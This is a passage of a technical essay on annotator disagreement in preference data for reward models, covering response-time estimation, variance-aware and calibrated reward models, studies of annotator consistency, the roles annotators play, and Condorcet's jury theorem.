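Choices among three options also don't show whether a person's tastes last. As with mixed logit, the percentages would be the same if everyone drew new taste weights before each choice, so a developer still needs to know which answers came from the same person.

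### How long people take

Shirali and colleagues, among others, proved that anonymous choices alone cannot reveal average utility. But someone who strongly prefers one answer usually decides faster than someone who hardly cares. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this difference to estimate average utility in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person considering A and B keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero and fluctuates at random. It also drifts at a steady rate v, the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The person chooses A if the total reaches a boundary b and B if it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is

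P(A over B) = σ(2bv),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The average time to decide is (b/v) tanh(bv), which shrinks as the preference gets stronger in either direction.

Response times can distinguish populations that vote identically. In the earlier population, 60% favour A by 2 units on the logistic scale and 40% favour B by 4. If b is 1, the two groups' drifts are 1 and −2. A wins 53.6% of comparisons, as it would if everyone favoured A by 0.14. In the divided population, choosing A takes 0.76 units of time on average and choosing B takes 0.53. If everyone favoured A by 0.14, both choices would take about 1 unit on average.

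Echenique and colleagues turn each timed choice into an estimate of v. They count a choice of A as a positive number and a choice of B as a negative one, and give faster choices larger numbers. With b at 1, a choice made in a quarter of a unit of time counts about 19 times as much as one made in a full unit. They also estimate b from the response times. They prove that the average of these numbers approaches the average utility difference as the data grow, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

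An annotator who clicks without reading also answers fast. Random clicks cancel out on average, but a habit of picking the longer answer would not. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but a hasty person has a lower one, so their mild preferences can look strong. An extension allows for a fixed reading time before the decision starts, but the time needed to read two chatbot answers varies greatly.

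The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted each person's preferences separately and averaged them. Then they hid who had made each choice and tried to recover the average from samples of up to 5,000 choices. The direction of the estimated preferences was about 4 degrees off with response times, and between 6 and 7 degrees off using Bradley–Terry without them. The improvement is real but small, and the task had only two features and very little to read. Standard datasets for training reward models do not yet record response times.

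One timed choice per person cannot show whether a preference lasts, just as with choices among three options. A fast choice of B may come from someone who always strongly prefers B or from someone who strongly prefers it only today.

### Giving each answer or prompt its own spread

Thurstone allowed some stimuli a wider dispersion than others, and two papers from 2026 bring this back to preference training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer an average utility r and a standard deviation s. With normal noise,

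P(A over B) = F((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

which is Thurstone's Case III. A 70% vote for A could come from a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10.

Fang and colleagues prove that the votes alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of this scale. Thurstone used a single sample to set both, which works if people compare the same samples in many combinations. But a typical training dataset has one comparison per prompt, so researchers would have to estimate two averages and two spreads from a single percentage.

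The proposed solution is to judge each answer on its own against two fixed thresholds, called anchors. The percentages of judgements that place the answer above each threshold are enough to determine its average utility and its spread. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 2 on the utility scale. If 84% of judgements place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, the answer has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

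In the experiments, however, an existing reward model or a language model made these judgements instead of people. It scored each answer, and the researchers divided the scores into low, middle and high. The theory assumes that these anchor labels reflect the same underlying utilities as the comparisons, but the labels came from one automated source, while the comparisons came from several annotators or simulated judges per pair. If the automated judge's scores are hard to predict from the text, the fitted spread may be wide even for an answer that people agree on.

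The anchors improved the reward models, though not in every test. Among models trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 80.4% for one trained with anchor labels from one of the language models. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%, but it rose by half a point when the models were trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset instead. The Bradley–Terry models were trained without the anchor labels, so the improvement may come from the labels' extra information about quality rather than from a better measure of disagreement.

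Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt a noise scale q instead:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q).

A vague request might have a large q, which moves the votes on all its answers closer to 50–50. Forced choices can be used to estimate only the ratio of the gap to q. To separate the gap from q, Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer. They turn each rating into a margin, the amount by which the preferred answer should outscore the other, and subtract it from the gap before dividing by q.

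They prove that known margins can determine q only if the margins are not differences between fixed numbers attached to the answers. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three, and q could still be anything. If the margin for A over C is 3 instead, no such numbers exist, and the mismatch of 1 unit determines q, provided we know the exact values of the margin-adjusted gaps after division by q. Annotators' labels do not supply those values, and even with them, a single pair of answers could not determine q.

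Since most prompts in the data have only one pair, Khorasani and colleagues estimate q from the errors of preliminary models on prompts outside their training data, then train a small network to predict q from the prompt. They say the estimate may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task, an unclear request or other errors by the preliminary models, and that they have not shown it to equal the true noise. Variation in the length of answers can also change it. Their best version, which corrects for length, beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts, as judged by an existing reward model. The method is therefore useful for training, but this improvement is not evidence that q measures how much people waver.

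Even a perfectly estimated spread would not separate lasting differences between people from each person's own fluctuations, because it combines the two, as the dispersion in Thurstone's group studies did. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by the low end of each answer's estimated range led to higher scores from another reward model. As in distributional preference learning, choosing this cautiously also penalizes answers that people disagree about only because their tastes differ.

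### Treating disagreement as informative from the start

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight, without trying to separate noise from disagreement. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, for example, the models that score A higher should have 70% of the weight. Developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users several answers, let users pick a chatbot, or draw one at random according to the weights.

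A fairly small set of reward models is enough to approximate the share of annotators who prefer A. If we draw k annotators at random and build one model to copy each annotator's preferences, the share of models that rank A higher estimates this with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error is therefore no more than 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt. Their practical method adds one model at a time and trains it to correct the remaining errors.

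On four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched the votes better than any single reward model could. But in this test a single model had to predict a unanimous vote for one answer in each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70/30 vote for answer A over answer B, by scoring A 0.85 higher. The set adds several complete rankings, and chatbots trained on different rankings can learn to behave differently. The models in a set did rank answers to new prompts differently.

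These rankings need not belong to any real group of people. Suppose half the annotators want long answers and half want short ones, and half want a formal tone and half a casual one. If each pair of answers differs in only one of these features, a set of two models is perfectly calibrated when one favours long formal answers and the other short casual ones. A set is also perfectly calibrated if one model favours long casual answers and the other short formal ones. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous votes cannot reveal the true mixture of preferences, and aim only for a set that reproduces the votes. They add that pairwise data cannot guarantee the right shares of first choices among three or more answers.

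The method assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference for every pair, so it represents wavering as a minority's view. In the earlier population, where 83 people favour A, 17 favour B and each picks their favourite 80% of the time, a calibrated set gives B 30% of the weight, although only 17% of people favour it. If all 100 people favour A and pick it 70% of the time, B still gets 30%. A chatbot drawn at random from the set would then give B in three conversations out of ten, although nobody favours it. A single reward model trained on the same votes ranks A first in both cases, which is appropriate when people are only wavering but fails a minority that consistently favours B.

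## What do studies of annotators find behind disagreement?

Researchers can't tell from votes alone why people disagree, so some have studied the annotators and the answers they judged. They have read contested answers to work out what divided people, asked the same person the same question again, and changed the form of the question. Their results point to at least five sources of disagreement: accidental mistakes, unclear instructions, different interpretations of a word such as "helpful", preferences that people have not really formed, and stable differences in values.

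### What contested answers look like

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual annotators' judgements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two chatbot answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or say one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between a person's two ratings as that person's preference.

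A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The public version of HelpSteer2 originally left out pairs with high disagreement.

The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way.

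| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
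| | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could prefer either answer without being mistaken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' errors.

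The table supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. If one answer is much longer than the other, a coder will naturally pick length as the cause, even if the annotators who disagreed hardly cared about length. The coders also agreed only moderately with one another. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was just under 0.6 for both datasets. Nobody checked whether the people who chose the short answer would choose it again.

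Reward models trained on these data scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the scores differed by 1.57 points on average when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and by 1.34 points when annotators had significant preferences in both directions. The difference was 0.86 when most annotators had called a tie.

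Those figures come from training on one combined label per pair. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label instead made it less confident about every kind of pair. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% for agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% for ties. The closeness of two scores still did not identify the contested pairs. In a random draw of one contested pair and one other pair, the contested pair had the closer scores 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The task is hard because a reward model has to predict from the text alone which answers will divide people.

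Zhang and colleagues did better by giving each answer a mean and a spread. They also let the two answers' values correlate during training, more strongly when more annotators had called a tie. This is Thurstone's full law of comparative judgment, including the correlation that he usually set to zero. The new model picked out the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable. Language models used as judges are also poor at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. One named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

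### Slips

The table's class of errors is the obvious place to look for annotators' mistakes, since some annotators may have missed a false statement that others caught. But Zhang and colleagues note that annotators can also notice the same error and differ over how much it matters, so the 14% and 24% include some disagreements in which no annotator made a mistake.

Researchers use the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that need not be mistakes. One way to tell whether a difference is a mistake is to ask whether the question has a single correct answer. Someone who prefers "London" to "Paris" as the capital of France has made a mistake, while someone who prefers summer to autumn as the best season has not. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators apply this test to 150 pairs of answers from six preference datasets. About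 70% of the pairs responded to questions with more than one correct answer. In 26 pairs, the two answers were paraphrases, so annotators had almost no basis for preferring one.

The same three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The predictions of a widely used reward model correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the question had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several. Three people's guesses are weak evidence of how a larger group would vote. Sorting the questions by whether they have one correct answer or several is more useful, because it shows how often a dissenting annotator could have been right. It doesn't show that the annotator was right, since an answer of a permissible kind may still contain a mistake.

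Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. After each choice in the larger of their two experiments, a window named the chosen patient and asked for confirmation. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the hardest cases, which suggests that pressing the wrong button explains little of the inconsistency in their choices. Haste does not explain much of it either. On one divisive case, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they made their usual choice and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it.

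An annotator who reads hundreds of long chatbot answers for pay may slip more often than this. In these studies, slips account for only a minority of the disagreement.

### Unclear instructions and different readings of a word

About a fifth of the contested pairs in each of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets involved an unclear request. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server is like, and the other showed only a command prompt. Two annotators who chose differently might want the same thing from a chatbot but have guessed differently at what this user meant.

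The instructions to annotators can also be unclear. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the "quality" of answers in 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and deliberately did not define quality. Two students judged each pair, and each student judged the same pairs twice at different times, once by rating every answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers or saying they had no preference.

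| Who and how | Same verdict | Same verdict, or at least one "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 81% |
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 86% |
| One student, choosing and rating | 60% | 88% |

A student's verdicts in the two formats differed about as often as two students' verdicts in the same format. Some of the differences between formats are an artefact, because two equal ratings count as "no preference" even if the student would pick a favourite when asked to. Without these cases (last column), only 12% of a student's verdicts reversed between formats.

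Only about a quarter of the pairs with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the individual answers. But with just two judges per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs look contested, so the overlap would have been modest even if the format made no difference.

Annotators may also disagree because each has a clear but different understanding of an instruction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating the question would not reveal the difference, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" answers consistently. Researchers would have to interview annotators about how they apply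 the word, or test statistically whether the questions measure the same thing in different groups.

Psychologists who design questionnaires have found many examples of this problem. It is also a plausible explanation for disagreement in preference data, but there is little direct evidence for it because none of these studies asked annotators what they took the word to mean.

### Preferences that people have not formed

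In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to annotators and distinguish four types of response:

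- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot and might put together differently next time. It calls for better questions and cautious interpretation.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task, as when an annotator misunderstands the rating scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
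- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, and usually lasts over time and across wordings. Only here do they recommend methods that preserve disagreement.

They do not reject random utility models outright. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they regard that as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. But they object that the model treats this person the same as someone who has no preference, or someone whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the options.

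Repeated ratings can show how often people contradict themselves. A search of PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same annotator had scored nearly the same exchange on a 100-point scale. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. However, only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, so in the others the annotator may have responded to a real difference.

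The researchers examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. One annotator had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artefacts, a chatbot had repeated the user's words, and the annotator rated this 47 once and 1 another time. The annotator had probably not read it properly.

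The researchers classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from their method, since they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the shares do not show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' responses in general. A rating can also change because an annotator uses the scale differently that day, and they might still choose the same answer when comparing two.

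Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affects ratings using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests are. They found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. Each person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and another at 0.

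The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed, at 80 and 65. If the ratings had only varied at random, the averages should have been about equal. Either the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction, or the requests were less equivalent than the researchers thought. A noise term that averages to zero cannot represent such a shift, and collecting more ratings of the same wording would not remove it.

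### Choices that people did not notice had changed

Researchers can also test a preference by checking whether people recognise it as their own. In a choice-blindness experiment, the researcher secretly replaces what someone has chosen and sees whether they object. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on 50 online participants, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with only their selected answer and a request to justify their choice. Four of these pages showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as the one they had selected.

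Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This is good evidence that people do not reliably keep track of which of two unfamiliar texts they just chose, at least when they can no longer compare them. They can also give reasons for a choice they did not make, so developers should be careful about treating written justifications as proof of a real preference.

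But the experiment did not test whether the original choices were stable, because nobody had to choose again. Wu names that as a task for future work. Someone can have a lasting preference for accurate answers and still forget which of two answers about Lucifer they picked. The justifications themselves suggest that many original choices left a trace:

| Content of the justification | Share of 200 swaps |
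|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Matches the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this coding, with some manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped text, much less than 91%.

Wu connects the choice blindness result to errors in training data. In a separate experiment, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers might not notice such errors. But an annotator who overlooks a swapped page has not reversed a label, because the form has already recorded the original choice. Choice blindness is a reason to test whether annotators' preferences last, but it isn't yet evidence that they don't.

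### Whom a consistency filter removes

If some responses reflect no preference, a developer might want to drop the annotators who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The interpretation of these changes depends on how they measured consistency.

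For this test, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much one annotator's ratings varied across the different prompts within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance expected in a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The ratio doesn't measure whether annotators contradict themselves or how far their ratings are from other people's.

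Suppose three prompts concern pupils' privacy. One asks how a school records grades, another which personal details it keeps, and the third how to steal those details. An annotator who rates the prompts 10, 40 and 95 has high variance within the theme, even if they would give the same ratings next week, while an annotator who rates all three at 90 has no variance. If the two annotators' other ratings vary equally, the first scores as less consistent on this measure, although they may just be drawing finer distinctions.

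The filter mostly removes permissive raters. The less consistent half of annotators rated the prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and across annotators the inconsistency ratio correlated with the mean harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases harm judgements towards leniency. The effect may partly run the other way, because someone who rates nearly every request in a dangerous theme close to 100 has little room to vary within that theme and so will look consistent.

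The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so if the halves are equal in size, removing the permissive one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flipped labels come from simulated panels of five annotators. The paper's appendix reports 17 prompts whose label changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Drawing panels from a random half of the annotators would probably also flip some close votes.

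Like Hinckley's exclusion rule, the filter may treat an unusual way of judging as a poor one. Annotators' age, education, politics and other recorded traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so the filter probably does not single out a demographic group, but it could still single out a lenient view of what counts as harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

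Asking annotators exactly the same question twice would be a fairer test of whether they contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's work, with at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### What remains when people answer again

The kidney studies come closest to this design. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, 52 people answered at least 300 questions each, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions or the order of their features changed to make them harder to recognise. On three easy comparisons, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient. People disagreed on the other three, but each person made their own more common choice about 86% to 88% of the time.

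People disagree with one another partly because each person's own answers vary. Subtracting that variation leaves the persistent disagreement, which can be roughly calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Vote on the comparison | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Share of disagreement that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 37 | 47% | 20% | 56% |
| 53 to 47 | 50% | 19% | 61% |
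| 72 to 28 | 40% | 17% | 58% |

More than half of the disagreement on each divisive case was therefore persistent, at least over two weeks. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make this estimate too high. An accurate model would need to include both lasting differences between participants and wavering by individuals, with the lasting differences accounting for most of the disagreement.

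Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73%. One session contains so few answers that even a perfectly consistent rule would have reached only 89%, so the gap is more substantial than it looks. The comparison probably still understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used more answers and were therefore more precise.

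*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, found similar instability. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They changed their answers more often when a case involved more trade-offs. About 1,400 people had started the study, but the researchers kept only those who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, so these were the more diligent participants.

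Some of these changes may not be noise either. Many participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They might have been working out what they really thought, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that the developer cannot tell them apart from choices alone, even when the same person answers repeatedly for two weeks.

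Evidence of this quality is scarcer for chatbot answers. Ten people who compared personalised answers again after three days repeated 68% of their choices, but each had judged different answers, so there is no rate of agreement between them to compare with that figure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model answers on form, on meaning and overall. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Ratings from different annotators correlated at 0.69 for form but only about 0.45 for meaning. This suggests that people can judge such texts consistently and still disagree with each other, though the ratings seem to measure how similar the answers were rather than which was better.

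Lasting disagreement can reflect differences in taste as well as values. Values are a fairly convincing explanation in the kidney studies, because everyone saw the same few facts about each patient and had to decide how much waiting time, dependants or years of life should count. A lasting preference for short chatbot answers is better described as a taste. Disagreements over refusals in MultiPref come closer to a conflict of values, for example over whether a chatbot should describe acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. Showing the same annotators those refusals again a few weeks later would reveal how many hold a settled view.

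## When does disagreement count as error?

A choice is an error only if it falls short of some standard, and a record of choices does not contain that standard. Asking annotators the same question again can therefore show whether their views are settled, but not whether they are mistaken. An annotator who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will pick the wrong answer every time, while one who finds two accurate answers equally good may switch between them without making a mistake.

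### Five possible standards

Suppose a user asks how to punish a dog that bites. Answer A declines to discuss hitting animals. Answer B describes a light smack and falsely says that most vets recommend it. Of 100 annotators, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. Here are five standards by which the 40 might be wrong.

| Standard | How someone who chose B could be wrong |
|---|---|
| A fact about the answer | They believed the claim about vets |
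| A moral fact, if there are any | Hitting a dog is wrong, and they thought it acceptable |
| The designers' policy | The designers want the chatbot to decline, and they thought otherwise |
| The population's average attitude | They thought most people would prefer B, and most people prefer A |
| The annotator's own settled view | They misread B, and would have chosen A if they had read it properly |

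Anyone can be wrong about what vets recommend, including the designers and most of the population. The same goes for moral facts, if they exist. The designers can misapply their own policy, but they decide what it is, so an annotator who dislikes it has to appeal to another standard. The population's average attitude cannot be wrong, although any member can misjudge what it is. Annotators usually know their own views best, but they can still click the wrong answer or overlook something they care about.

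The average attitude is easy to misuse as a standard for judging individual answers. An annotator who says that most people would prefer B is making a claim about other people, which a survey could refute, but an annotator who says "I prefer B" is not. Similarly, people who give a minority answer in an opinion poll have not answered incorrectly, because their answers are part of what the poll measures.

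One choice can meet some of these standards and fail others. An annotator who knows that the claim about vets is false, but thinks owners should get a frank answer, may choose B because it fits their own settled view, even though it goes against the designers' policy. An ordinary reward model compares that choice only with the fitted scores, which roughly follow each answer's average share of the vote. If the scores do not predict the choice, it counts as statistical noise. Calling it an error also requires showing that the pooled vote is a good guide to one of the standards in the table.

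### What the annotators are there to do

Developers seldom say which standard they have in mind. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) traces this omission to a more basic one, that they seldom say what role annotators have. He distinguishes three roles.

Annotators may stand in for designers who don't have time to decide every case themselves. Their job is then to choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them.

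Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the designers do not know. This could be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's attitudes, such as which words it finds offensive. Ignoring the annotators would then be irrational, just as ignoring a witness would be. Coyne considers Anthropic's early assistant the best example, because the researchers left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the annotators.

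Finally, annotators may have the authority to decide. The designers then have a reason to follow their choice even if it is not evidence of what is correct. Coyne compares a panel with this authority to a "mini-legislature". He thinks a lone annotator lacks it, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to follow its decisions.

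The roles call for different treatment of disagreement:

| Role | Suitable agreement checks | What to train on when annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Compare annotators with the designers and with one another | Usually the majority's choice |
| Give evidence about a fact | Compare annotators with one another | Usually the majority's choice |
| Give evidence about a community's attitudes | Neither | The share who chose each answer |
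| Exercise authority | Neither | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps the majority's choice |

Agreement checks do the most damage when annotators represent a community. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, and developers drop half of the B group for disagreeing too often, the split becomes 75–25 and the dataset no longer describes the community. The checks make more sense for factual questions, although annotators who agree may all have made the same mistake. Asking each person the same question again is useful in more roles than checking agreement, because it compares people only with themselves.

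Many projects mix the roles, and Coyne regards some mixtures as coherent. For example, designers who want to follow the public's standards should choose annotators who know or share those standards. But a developer cannot consistently treat annotators as the public's representatives and also remove them for disagreeing with its staff.

The instructions can also leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose idea of harm to apply. One might guess at company policy, another consult their own conscience and a third think about public opinion. All three could answer correctly by the standard they chose and still disagree. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between annotators, though he does not test it.

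Some of Coyne's classifications are debatable. DeepMind asked annotators whether a chatbot's answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", which he counts as gathering evidence. But since the designers wrote the rules, annotators who apply them could equally be extending the designers' judgement. He also gives jury learning as an example of authority. This method models each annotator separately and lets its user choose which groups decide a question and in what proportions. But a jury that the developer can choose freely lacks the random selection that Coyne says would give it authority.

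Coyne recommends splitting what annotators judge into parts and matching each part to a role. In the dog example, people with veterinary knowledge could check the claim about vets, a sample of the public could say whether the description is offensive, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should discuss the subject at all. One of Coyne's own examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact that no vote can change, but he would still give a representative panel authority over whether the chatbot declines.

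### When a majority is evidence

The best argument for treating a minority's choices as mistakes is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and that probability approaches certainty.

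Suppose 11 annotators each have a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ = 0.753,

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of 11. The judgements behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so a longer series of tosses is more likely to show which way the weight leans.

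Larger panels give much stronger evidence. If A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and 100 such annotators split 60–40 in favour of A, the odds that A is correct are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Under these conditions a developer would be right to treat the 40 votes for B as mistakes and train only on the majority's choice.

Now suppose that 60% of a large population always choose A and 40% always choose B, because they want different things from a chatbot. A random panel of 11 still has a 75% chance of producing a majority for A, since the calculation uses only the chance that a randomly chosen annotator votes for A. Adding annotators makes a majority for A more likely, but that majority shows only that more people prefer A. It would be evidence that A is correct only if there were a correct answer and each person had reached their view independently, with a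 better than even chance of being right.

Condorcet's conditions can also fail when everyone is trying to judge the same fact. Voters who rely on the same evidence or share the same assumptions tend to be right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because people can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. Each is then right 60% of the time overall. The last two columns of the table compare them with the settled population.

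| Annotators | Independent judgements: majority is right | Some misleading questions: majority is right | Two settled groups: larger group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 98% |

When some questions are misleading, adding annotators cannot raise the figure above 80%, and on those questions a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's annotators may have faced such questions when they preferred answers with web links that did not work. If most people assume that an answer with links is better researched, hiring more annotators would make the wrong label more likely.

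A version of the theorem can apply even when people want different things. The entry discusses voters who each judge which option is better for themselves. Suppose option A is better for 60 voters and option B is better for the other 40, and each voter judges correctly 80% of the time. On average, A then gets 56 votes and B gets 44.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people better suited by A | 48 | 12 |
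| 40 people better suited by B | 8 | 32 |

The majority chose the answer that suits most people, but 32 of the 44 dissenting votes are correct and eight of the 56 majority votes are mistakes. A developer who treated all dissent as error would misclassify 40 of the 100 votes. The majority can also choose the answer that suits fewer people if one group judges its own interests less well than the other. If the 60 people whom A suits chose correctly only 60% of the time and the other 40 chose correctly 95% of the time, A would get just 38 votes.

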